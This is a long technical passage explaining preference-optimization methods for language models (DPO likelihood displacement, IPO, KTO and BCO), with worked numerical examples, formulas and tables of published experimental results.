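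Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must gain what the pair loses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They tested this by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

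| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a leading space), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

Some of the gain went to spelling variants, which is harmless. But when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning often gained as well.

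A toy version of their analysis shows how this can happen. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have related numbers. Suppose each word has only one number, which measures disagreement, with Yes at −1, No at 1 and Never at 1.5. To prefer No over Never, training shifts the model's internal state in the direction of No minus Never, which is −0.5. Each word's score then changes by its number times −0.5, so Yes gains 0.5, No loses 0.5 and Never loses 0.75. No has risen relative to Never, as intended, but the only score that has increased is that of Yes.

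Training also raises the score of the chosen word directly, so displacement occurs only when the indirect effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-word setting, the chosen response can't lose probability if the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. They cite this result to argue against an earlier explanation, the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the rejected response's probability shifts probability to responses that were already likely.

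For longer responses they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

```
CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w
```

H_w is the sum of the vectors the model computes at each position of the chosen response, H_l is the same sum for the rejected one, and the dot is the dot product, which turns two vectors into a single number. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure Pal and colleagues had suggested in their work on DPO-Positive, didn't predict the drop.

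Razin and colleagues tested DPO on two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They generated two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained the models to prefer refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. This shifted probability from refusals as a whole to other responses, including harmful ones.

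Deployed products may produce many such pairs, since the same model often writes both responses a user sees. However, the safety test is a deliberately hard case. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following and suggest that displacement is often benign there. Displacement is riskier on mathematics problems, because few responses are correct and almost any other response that gains probability will be wrong.

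### Remedies for displacement

One group of remedies adds a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response itself. Razin and colleagues place DPO-Positive in this group. In its simplest form the term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response:

```
loss = DPO loss − λ log π(y_w|x)
```

λ sets the strength of the extra term. With this term, log-ratios of +2 and −3 have a loss 6λ lower than log-ratios of −4 and −9. In the safety test, a term of this kind prevented the fall in refusals. But the term assumes that the chosen response deserves a high probability, which a comparison can't establish. In the painkiller example, it would train the model to recommend twice the safe dose.

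Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by removing pairs with similar responses. They adjusted the CHES scores for length, because a long rejected response tends to raise the score, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The same cut-offs would leave 25 to 75 of the 500 pairs in the invented log. A less repetitive dataset might not need such a severe cut.

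*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also treats pairs with small margins as noisy but argues that they can still provide useful local information. It counts a small change to the model as favourable if it raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A change that lowers both probabilities does not count, even if it widens the margin.

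Stopping early can also help. *AlphaPO*, by Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), reports that a slightly lower probability for the training responses can make a model's output more varied and help it generalise, while longer training makes displacement worse. Their method changes the shape of the reward as well:

```
reward = β × ( 1 − p^(−α) ) / α
```

Here p is the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), and α sets the shape of the reward. As α approaches zero, the reward becomes β log p, which the related method SimPO uses. Tuning α gave a relative improvement of 7% to 10% over SimPO on a chat benchmark for two models, but AlphaPO was only competitive on a third.

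A developer has to watch the chosen response's probability as well as the margin to know when to stop training. In an example from *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the rejected response's probability fell throughout, but the chosen response's probability rose slowly before it fell, so a check early in the run would have missed the decline.

Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the chosen response, and suggests that this spillover may contribute to displacement. If lowering the probability of the rejected response spreads in the same way, it would also lower the probability of a chosen response that resembles it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026),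 which looks for losses that avoid displacement, describes the theory as still partial.

### Near-certain preferences and overfitting

DPO can also move the policy too far when the data make a preference look more certain than it is. Suppose 80% of users would prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the right margin is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. But a log usually holds only one user's choice for each pair, so the recorded preference is 100%. Even if three users chose independently, all three would choose A about half the time.

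When the recorded preference is 100%, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.474 at a margin of 0.5 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. So β, which should keep the policy near the reference model, affects only how quickly training reaches that result.

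The paper suggests that standard RLHF suffers less from this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which stops it from fitting the infinite difference in reward implied when one response is always preferred. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which the same paper introduces, gives the gap between the log-ratios a finite target:

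```
IPO loss = ( s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l) − 1/(2τ) )²
```

The parameter τ has the same role as β in the original objective. IPO maximises the probability that the policy's response wins a comparison, which can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's reward is based on the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. IPO's target for the gap comes from using each pair twice. The gap should be 1/τ when the chosen response comes first and 0 when the order is reversed, so the best compromise is halfway between them, at 1/(2τ).

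With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The log-ratios of +2 and −3 in the worked example already give that gap, so IPO makes no further change to the pair. DPO with β = 0.1 would keep widening the gap, with a gradient weight of 0.38. If the gap were 8, IPO would reduce it.

Consider two responses that the reference model gives 50% each, when every user prefers the first. The optimal probabilities of that response are:

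| β or τ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training small policies with three possible actions. When one action won both of its comparisons, DPO pushed the policy towards always choosing it, whatever the value of τ, while IPO kept the policy closer to the reference under strong regularisation. DPO also eliminated an action that had never won, which is a concern for user logs, where a response may appear in only one comparison and lose it. These experiments involved no language models, so they support the mathematics but don't show how much IPO improves a chat assistant.

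IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so −4 and −9 meet the target just as +2 and −3 do. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO in their one-word experiments and in their tests on longer responses.

Some preferences are certain. In mathematics, a correct answer should always beat an incorrect one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the two solutions often share many tokens, so pushing the incorrect solution's probability towards zero can also lower the probability of steps that the correct one needs. The same could happen with two versions of a program that differ by one line, if one passes its tests and the other fails.

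Mistaken choices call for a different correction. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) summarises robust DPO, which allows for a share ε of noisy labels by weighting each update in proportion to:

```
(1 − ε) × σ(−margin)  +  ε × σ(margin)
```

With ε = 0.1, this quantity falls towards 0.1 rather than zero as the margin grows. Robust DPO therefore keeps increasing the margin on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, so it doesn't replace IPO's finite target. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when raters contradict one another, the optimal DPO policy can, in the worst case, favour the minority's choice.

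*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between models to limit overfitting. The method divides the pairs into separate subsets, trains one policy on each, and combines the policies, favouring responses on which they agree. With five subsets, the 500 pairs in the invented log would give each policy only 100. Barla and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a separate parameter for every response, the method needs data covering the responses of one good policy, whereas the guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy that training might reach.

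## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization: learning from single responses marked good or bad

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can use all 1,000 thumbs ratings in the invented log, which DPO can't use because each one marks a single response. KTO compares each response with a reference point shared by the whole batch, so it doesn't need a second response to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues based the method on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between uncertain outcomes.

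### The value function from prospect theory

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted this function to people's answers about monetary gambles:

```
value =          (z − z₀)^0.88     if the outcome z is at or above the reference point z₀
value = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88     if it is below
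```

The numbers 0.88 and 2.25 are medians, and individuals vary. Suppose a coin toss wins $150 or loses $100. The bet gains $25 on average, but the win has a value of 82 and the loss a value of −129, so a typical person refuses it. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this out because users never see the probabilities of all the responses a model could have given.

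In KTO the outcome is the log-ratio of a response. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced both curves with the logistic function σ, which DPO also uses. This function is steepest at the reference point and flattens on either side. They acknowledge that people almost certainly don't perceive the quality of text the way they perceive gambling wins.

DPO fits the same template. Its reference point is the implied reward of the rejected response, and its value function is log σ. Ethayarajh and colleagues call losses of this type human-aware losses and prove that PPO's clipped loss is one too. Prospect theory alone therefore can't explain why KTO would do better or worse than DPO. The two methods differ in their reference points and in the shapes of their value functions.

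### The loss, term by term

```
good response:   loss = λ_good × [ 1 − σ( β (s(x,y) − z₀) ) ]
bad response:    loss = λ_bad  × [ 1 − σ( β (z₀ − s(x,y)) ) ]
```

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. The loss is low when a good response's log-ratio is well above z₀ or a bad response's log-ratio is well below it. β determines how soon the loss curve flattens. The weights λ_good and λ_bad (λ_D and λ_U in the paper) set how much each kind of example counts.

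The table uses the log-ratios from the DPO example, +2 and −3, but the two responses can now belong to different prompts. β is 0.1, z₀ is 1 and both weights are 1.

| | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | +2 | −3 |
| Distance from z₀ in the desired direction | 1 | 4 |
| Distance times β | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value, σ of the line above | 0.525 | 0.599 |
| Loss | 0.475 | 0.401 |
| Gradient weight | 0.249 | 0.240 |

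In KTO, the gradient weight is the value times one minus the value:

```
good response:   update  ∝  + λ_good × β × value × (1 − value) × ∇ log π(y|x)
bad response:    update  ∝  − λ_bad  × β × value × (1 − value) × ∇ log π(y|x)
```

The weight peaks at 0.25 when the log-ratio equals z₀. DPO would give both responses the same weight of 0.38, whereas KTO weights each one separately.

The reference point is meant to stop the policy from lowering its loss by making everything more likely. If training raised the good response's log-ratio from 2 to 5 but also raised z₀ from 1 to 4, the loss would still be 0.475. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the policy therefore has to learn what specifically makes a response good.

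This argument is weaker than it looks, because the training program treats z₀ as a fixed number when it computes each update, a choice Ethayarajh and colleagues made for stability. The updates therefore don't minimise the KL divergence directly, and z₀ only changes how much weight each example receives. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that KTO doesn't explicitly optimise its stated loss, which could in principle keep training from converging.

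### Estimating the reference point from mismatched pairs

Measuring z₀ exactly would mean generating new responses from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead shifts the responses in a batch by one place, so that each prompt gets the response to a different prompt.

Suppose a batch has four prompts, which ask for a capital city, a poem, a bug fix and a recipe. The program pairs each prompt with the response to the next one, so the question about the capital gets the poem, and the last prompt, for a recipe, gets the name of the capital. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched responses. If they are 1.5, −0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, the average is 1, as in the worked example. If the average is negative, the program sets z₀ to zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative. The calculation requires one extra pass through the model and at least two examples per batch.

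The correctly matched responses would be a poor choice for estimating z₀, because they are often in the dataset for being very good or very bad, and training gives such responses unusually large log-ratios. But the mismatched ones are also unrepresentative, since a policy would hardly ever answer a request for a poem with a bug fix. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the bias and reply that people's own reference points are biased towards whatever they judged recently. Scores fell when they removed z₀, which is better evidence for including it than this analogy.

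If developers have already fine-tuned the model on the same good responses and use the result as the reference model, the estimate quickly approaches zero. They can then set z₀ to zero and skip the extra pass.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, use the average log-ratio of the correctly matched responses in the batch as the reference point. They train diffusion language models, which refine all parts of a text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right, and for which even the log-ratio has to be estimated. If a good response has a log-ratio of +2 and a bad one −3, the average is −0.5, so the good response is 2.5 above the reference point and the bad one 2.5 below. In slides for a 2026 workshop, Jindal and colleagues report that using this reference point instead of none raised the trained model's win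 rate against the original by 5 to 9 points. They didn't compare it with a reference point estimated from mismatched pairs, so the result doesn't show which of the two works better.

No version of z₀ replaces the missing term β log Z(x). In the earlier example of a hard and an easy prompt, with β = 1, the best policy's exact KL divergence is 0.11 on the hard prompt and 0.05 on the easy one. A good response has a reward of 1 on either prompt, but it is 0.60 above the reference point on the hard prompt and only 0.08 above it on the easy one. KTO would therefore keep changing this policy, even though it is already the best one.

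### Weights for good and bad examples

Feedback logs rarely hold equal numbers of good and bad marks. From their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy:

```
1  ≤  (λ_good × number of good examples) / (λ_bad × number of bad examples)  ≤  1.5
```

With 700 thumbs-up, 300 thumbs-down and λ_bad = 1, λ_good should be between 0.43 and 0.64. Each thumbs-up then counts about half as much as a thumbs-down, and the good examples have a total weight of 300 to 450, compared with 300 for the bad ones.

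Feedback from users' written replies needs the opposite correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' hand-labelled sample had 9 positive reactions and 92 negative ones, so the rule would give each positive reaction a weight of 10 to 15. If a classifier mistook one sarcastic "great job" for praise, it would outweigh ten real complaints.

The rule is only a starting point. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tested unbalanced data, the best ratio was 1 on one dataset and about 1.33 on a mixture of three others. On a balanced dataset, raising λ_good from 1 to 1.33 lowered the score on a reasoning benchmark from 52.6 to 45.4, even though the change stayed within the recommended range. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving bad examples more total weight.

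The recommended range also reverses loss aversion, since it gives good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. Jindal and colleagues similarly found, by removing one kind of example at a time, that losing good examples hurt the model far more than losing bad ones, which matters for a product whose users mostly write to complain.

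The weights have another effect, which follows from the loss when users disagree about a response. If a share p of its marks are good, KTO raises its probability only when λ_good × p is greater than λ_bad × (1 − p). With λ_bad = 1, the thresholds are:

| λ_good | Share of good marks a response needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.64 | 61% |
| 0.43 | 70% |

At a weight of 0.43, the threshold equals the approval rate of the whole log. KTO then makes a response more likely if its approval rate is above that average, regardless of the prompt. Suppose users like 85% of answers to simple factual questions and 40% of answers to difficult tax questions. A mediocre factual answer that 75% of users like would become more likely, and an unusually helpful tax answer that 55% like would become less likely. A developer could reduce this error by setting the weights separately for each kind of prompt, if the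 log has enough marks for each.

### The experiments of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The training data combined three public preference datasets. GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the answers used for supervised fine-tuning.

When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO models trained without supervised fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation. KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

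Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested an even simpler method in the same setting. They ran a version of PPO on the stored responses, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This method matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama, though it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. This suggests that training on a good-or-bad signal can work well even without KTO's loss.

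In a second set of tests, they trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and changed one part of KTO at a time. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, and TyDi QA contains questions in many languages.

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
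| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 |
| KTO with z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 |
| KTO with DPO's value function, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 |
| KTO with a straight line as value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 |

KTO's best-known result is its 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K. Most of that lead disappears when log σ replaces σ, so the shape of the curve mattered more here than the reference point. When σ was replaced with a straight line, which never flattens, the model lost almost all its ability to solve the reasoning tasks. KTO also scored about 5 points below DPO on TyDi QA.

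The researchers made most of the labels by splitting preference pairs rather than collecting them from live users, so KTO might have benefited from seeing both halves of each pair. They ran two further experiments to check this. In one, they discarded up to 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones. With λ_good set to 13.33, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data.

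In the other, they kept only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. This removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the fine-tuning answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs. The margin of error was almost 4 points on each figure, so KTO did at least about as well as DPO with much less data.

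These experiments show that KTO doesn't need pairs, but they don't test it on feedback from a deployed product.

### Testing the theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer three theoretical reasons why KTO can match DPO on the same data. One is that KTO ignores examples that are very hard to learn, which are often mislabelled. The table compares the gradient weight each method gives a good response. The left-hand column shows the good response's implied reward minus that of the reference point, which in DPO is the rejected response.

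| Implied reward above the reference point | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| +2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| +5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO both stop training on examples that the policy already gets right. On examples that it gets badly wrong, DPO trains hardest and KTO almost stops. If a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a nonsensical answer, and the rest of the data has made such answers very unlikely, KTO barely changes the policy. It also learns little from a correct answer to an unusual question, so it can underfit, failing to learn patterns that are in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

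The filter is weak early in training. Before the first update, z₀ and every log-ratio are zero, so mislabelled examples have the same maximum weight of 0.25 as all the others. Even later, a response's probability must change a lot before its weight falls much. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 1, a good response with a log-ratio of −20 is almost 500 million times less likely than under the reference model, but it keeps 39% of the maximum weight. Long responses can reach such log-ratios because the log-ratio is summed over hundreds of tokens, but short ones seldom do.

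*SeaPO* (2025) trained models on preference data in which both responses to a prompt could be correct. DPO's results fluctuated slightly, while KTO's improved a little. When the researchers added clear errors to the rejected responses, DPO gained almost 4 points. This independent evidence fits the view that DPO depends more than KTO on clean pairs, though it doesn't show that KTO's vanishing gradient is the reason.

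The second argument concerns contradictory preferences, which can lead the best DPO policy to favour the minority's choice. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update with equal weights always makes A more likely relative to B. The best DPO policy favours B only if the reference model favours B by more than this ratio:

```
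( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)          p = share of raters who prefer A
```

| Split between A and B | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% to 40% | 58 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 80% to 20% | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

At the common setting of β = 0.1, a 60/40 split causes the problem only if the reference model favours the minority's answer by at least about 58 to 1. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, a much smaller ratio is enough.

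The comparison is also uneven, because it compares where DPO training ends with the direction of a single KTO update. DPO also moves towards the majority. If the reference model favours B by 100 to 1, DPO reduces this to about 1.7 to 1 and stops there, because β keeps it close to the reference model. KTO has no such stopping point in this example and keeps shifting probability from B to A until the gradient fades, even though 40% of raters prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves warn that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make users' preferences more uniform.

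Finally, they argue that predicting preferences correctly isn't the same as giving people value. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, but it changes the values KTO assigns if the reference point stays fixed. They suggest this may explain why KTO did especially well with human judges. In 214 comparisons for each model, people preferred the KTO model's answers to the fine-tuning answers 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 judged, at 65.2% to 60.0%.

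The explanation is speculative. If the reference point is the average reward for the prompt, raising all the rewards for that prompt by the same amount raises the reference point equally, so the values don't change. KTO also had no extra information about absolute quality in this test, since its labels came from the same dataset of comparisons as DPO's pairs.

### Independent comparisons with DPO

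*SimPO* (2024) compared many training methods on the same preference data, using two Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and two Llama 3 models with 8 billion. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for answer length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, KTO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, KTO |
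|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 15.1% | 13.1% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Mistral, instruct | 26.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3, base | 18.2% | 14.2% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3, instruct | 40.3% | 33.1% | 32.6% | 26.4% |

DPO won seven of the eight comparisons. But KTO's advantage in mathematics reappeared on the Mistral base model, where KTO scored 38.5 on GSM8K and DPO scored 21.8. The model had scored 28.1 before preference training, so KTO improved its mathematics and DPO made it worse. On the Mistral instruct model, DPO was ahead by 1.5 points, so KTO's large advantage on GSM8K depends on the kind of starting model.

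Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested newer models on data that differed from their training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles as well. They also trained OLMo-3-7B to respond safely to prompts about cybercrime and tested it on prompts about violence. For KTO, they split the pairs used for DPO into single responses, each labelled good or bad. In some runs, a larger model wrote the chosen responses for the new kind of prompt, and the original responses served as the rejected ones.

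| Test | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 89.9% | 81.1% |
| News summaries, trained on Reddit | 58.1% | 51.1% |
| News summaries, trained on the larger model's news summaries | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Safety on violence, trained on cybercrime without prior fine-tuning | 58.1% | 76.5% |
| Safety on violence, trained on the larger model's responses | 63.1% | over 95% |

The first three rows show how often GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, and the last two show the share of responses that a moderation tool did not flag. In the last row, supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 95.6%, and DPO then lowered that share by about a third. This resembles the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues observed after DPO.

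Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the method. For KTO, using the larger model's responses raised the win rate on news summaries by 32 points, while DPO and KTO were never more than 9 points apart on the summaries in the table. But the trained models' summaries also became much more alike, and about 10% of them followed a template that opened with "The article discusses".

The type of data also matters for tool calls. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) used training pairs in which the good and bad calls often differed in a single parameter value. It reports that DPO failed on these pairs because its gradient is the difference between two nearly identical terms. KTO trains on each call separately, but splitting the pairs may not solve the problem, because the two updates still largely cancel if both calls are in the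 data with similar weights.

Differences in training settings make all these comparisons harder to interpret. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affects results more than any other setting, and that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. For models with 8 billion parameters, they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, compared with a default of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. They attribute the need for a higher rate to KTO's smaller implied rewards.

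*SimPO* tuned the learning rate separately for each method, but the highest rate it tried was 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the recommended value for KTO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained both methods at 5 × 10⁻⁷, so any difference it found between them may partly reflect an undertrained KTO model.

But the learning rate can't explain everything. In most of their own 2024 experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran KTO at DPO's default rate, and it still did well. They used RMSProp rather than *SimPO*'s Adam, and batches of 32 examples rather than 128, which gives four times as many updates per pass through the data. The tests also differ, since GSM8K measures whether the final answer is correct and AlpacaEval measures whether GPT-4 prefers the response.

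Training on fresh responses from the current policy generally works better than training on stored ones. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reports that modified versions of DPO and KTO can match the results of training on fresh responses while using stored data, and can run up to six times as fast. If that holds for user logs, some of the weakness of offline KTO comes from how it uses old responses rather than from its binary labels.

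*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the KTO loss to train models on whether code ran correctly. A developer who compares KTO with DPO should tune the learning rate separately for each, trying a range that includes 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, and log the implied rewards of good and bad examples during training. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the rewards of bad examples should fall while those of good examples stay level or rise. If both fall, the learning rate is too high.

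## Classifier and regression losses for single labelled responses

Two other objectives for single labels keep training the policy on responses it gets badly wrong, which KTO mostly ignores. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) treats the policy as a classifier that predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) fits the size of the reward, so it can also use star ratings and test scores.

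### The implied reward as a classifier's score

A good-or-bad classifier usually computes a score, the logit, and converts it into a probability with σ. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance that the response is good, and a logit of 2 means 88%. Jung and colleagues use the implied reward β s(x,y) as the logit, so the policy and the reference model together form the classifier. In its plain form, the loss is the usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy:

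```
good response:   loss = −log σ(  β s(x,y) )
bad response:    loss = −log σ( −β s(x,y) )
```

The gradient weight of a good response is 1 − σ(β s), which follows the same curve as DPO's weight. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to developers who want to treat all examples equally. That isn't always an advantage, since KTO lost most of its lead in mathematics when Ethayarajh and colleagues gave it the same log σ curve.

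### Why the classifier loss exceeds the DPO loss

Suppose a good and a bad response answer the same prompt and have implied rewards a and b. The classifier loss for the two together is:

```
log(1 + e^(−a)) + log(1 + e^b)  =  log( 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b )
```

The DPO loss for the same pair is log(1 + e^(b−a)). The classifier loss has two more positive terms inside the logarithm, e^(−a) and e^b, so it is always larger.

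The extra terms depend on the values of the two rewards, not only on the gap between them. Subtracting the same number δ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged but can bring the classifier loss closer to the DPO loss. Jung and colleagues call this a reward shift. The product of the extra terms is e^(b−a) for any shift, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when δ is halfway between a and b. For implied rewards of 1.2 and 0.7, the best shift is 0.95.

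| | No shift | Shift of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the good response | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Logit of the bad response | 0.7 | −0.25 |
| Sum of the extra terms | 2.31 | 1.56 |
| Loss on the good response | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Loss on the bad response | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| Classifier loss | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| DPO loss | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Without the shift, most of the loss comes from the bad response, because the classifier predicts that both responses are good.

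A log of single labels has no pairs to take midpoints from, so BCO uses one shift for all the data:

```
δ = ( average β s of good responses  +  average β s of bad responses ) / 2

good response:   loss = −log σ( β s(x,y) − δ )
bad response:    loss = −log σ( δ − β s(x,y) )
```

In practice, δ is a moving average over recent batches. If the reward is the log-odds that users approve of a response, the correct logit is β s(x,y) + β log Z(x). BCO replaces β log Z(x) with −δ, which is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't account for some prompts being harder than others.

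The shift makes the loss less resistant to likelihood displacement, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. In the earlier example of a pair whose good response has become much less likely, the log-ratios are −4 and −9. With β = 0.1, the plain classifier loss is 1.25 for this pair and 1.15 for log-ratios of +2 and −3, so it favours the policy that made the good response more likely. With the best shift, both losses are 1.15.

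### What the upper bound guarantees

The DPO loss on a pair is never greater than the classifier loss on that pair, so driving the classifier loss towards zero also drives the DPO loss towards zero.

For most of training this guarantee is weak. Before the first update, the DPO loss is 0.693 and the classifier loss is twice that. From a classifier loss of 1.15, we can conclude only that the DPO loss is below 1.15, which was already true of the untrained policy. The DPO loss is guaranteed to have improved only once the classifier loss falls below 0.693. Even with the best shift, this requires a gap of 1.76 between the implied rewards, or almost 18 between the log-ratios when β is 0.1.

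The plain classifier loss and the DPO loss can also move in opposite directions. If the implied rewards for the preferred and rejected responses change from 1.2 and 0.7 to 0.2 and −0.2, the classifier loss drops from 1.37 to 1.20 while the DPO loss rises from 0.474 to 0.513. Jung and colleagues list the gap between the losses among their limitations and say its practical effects need further study.

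The proof also assumes two responses to the same prompt. If liked and disliked responses come from the same mix of prompts, the bound still holds on average over hypothetical pairs matched from them. If the mixes differ, the classifier loss no longer bounds any DPO loss that the developer cares about.

### When the prompts give away the label

If users give most of their thumbs-up to writing and most of their thumbs-down to code, a classifier can predict the label from the topic alone. Because the classifier here is the policy, training would lower the implied reward of logged code whether it was good or bad, perhaps by making code blocks less likely in general.

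Jung and colleagues described this problem in the first version of their paper, in April 2024, and corrected for it by weighting each thumbs-down:

```
weight(x) = share of thumbs-up prompts that are like x  /  share of thumbs-down prompts that are like x
```

Statisticians call this a density ratio. To estimate it, a developer trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the response got a thumbs-up. The classifier's odds of a thumbs-up equal the density ratio if the log has equal numbers of both labels, as the derivation in the 2024 version assumes. Otherwise the developer has to multiply the odds by the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up in the log.

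Here is one way the ratings in the invented week could divide between two topics:

| | Writing | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 86% | 14% | |
| Share of thumbs-down | 20% | 80% | |
| Weight of each thumbs-down | 4.29 | 0.18 | |
| Thumbs-down after weighting | 257 | 43 | 300 |

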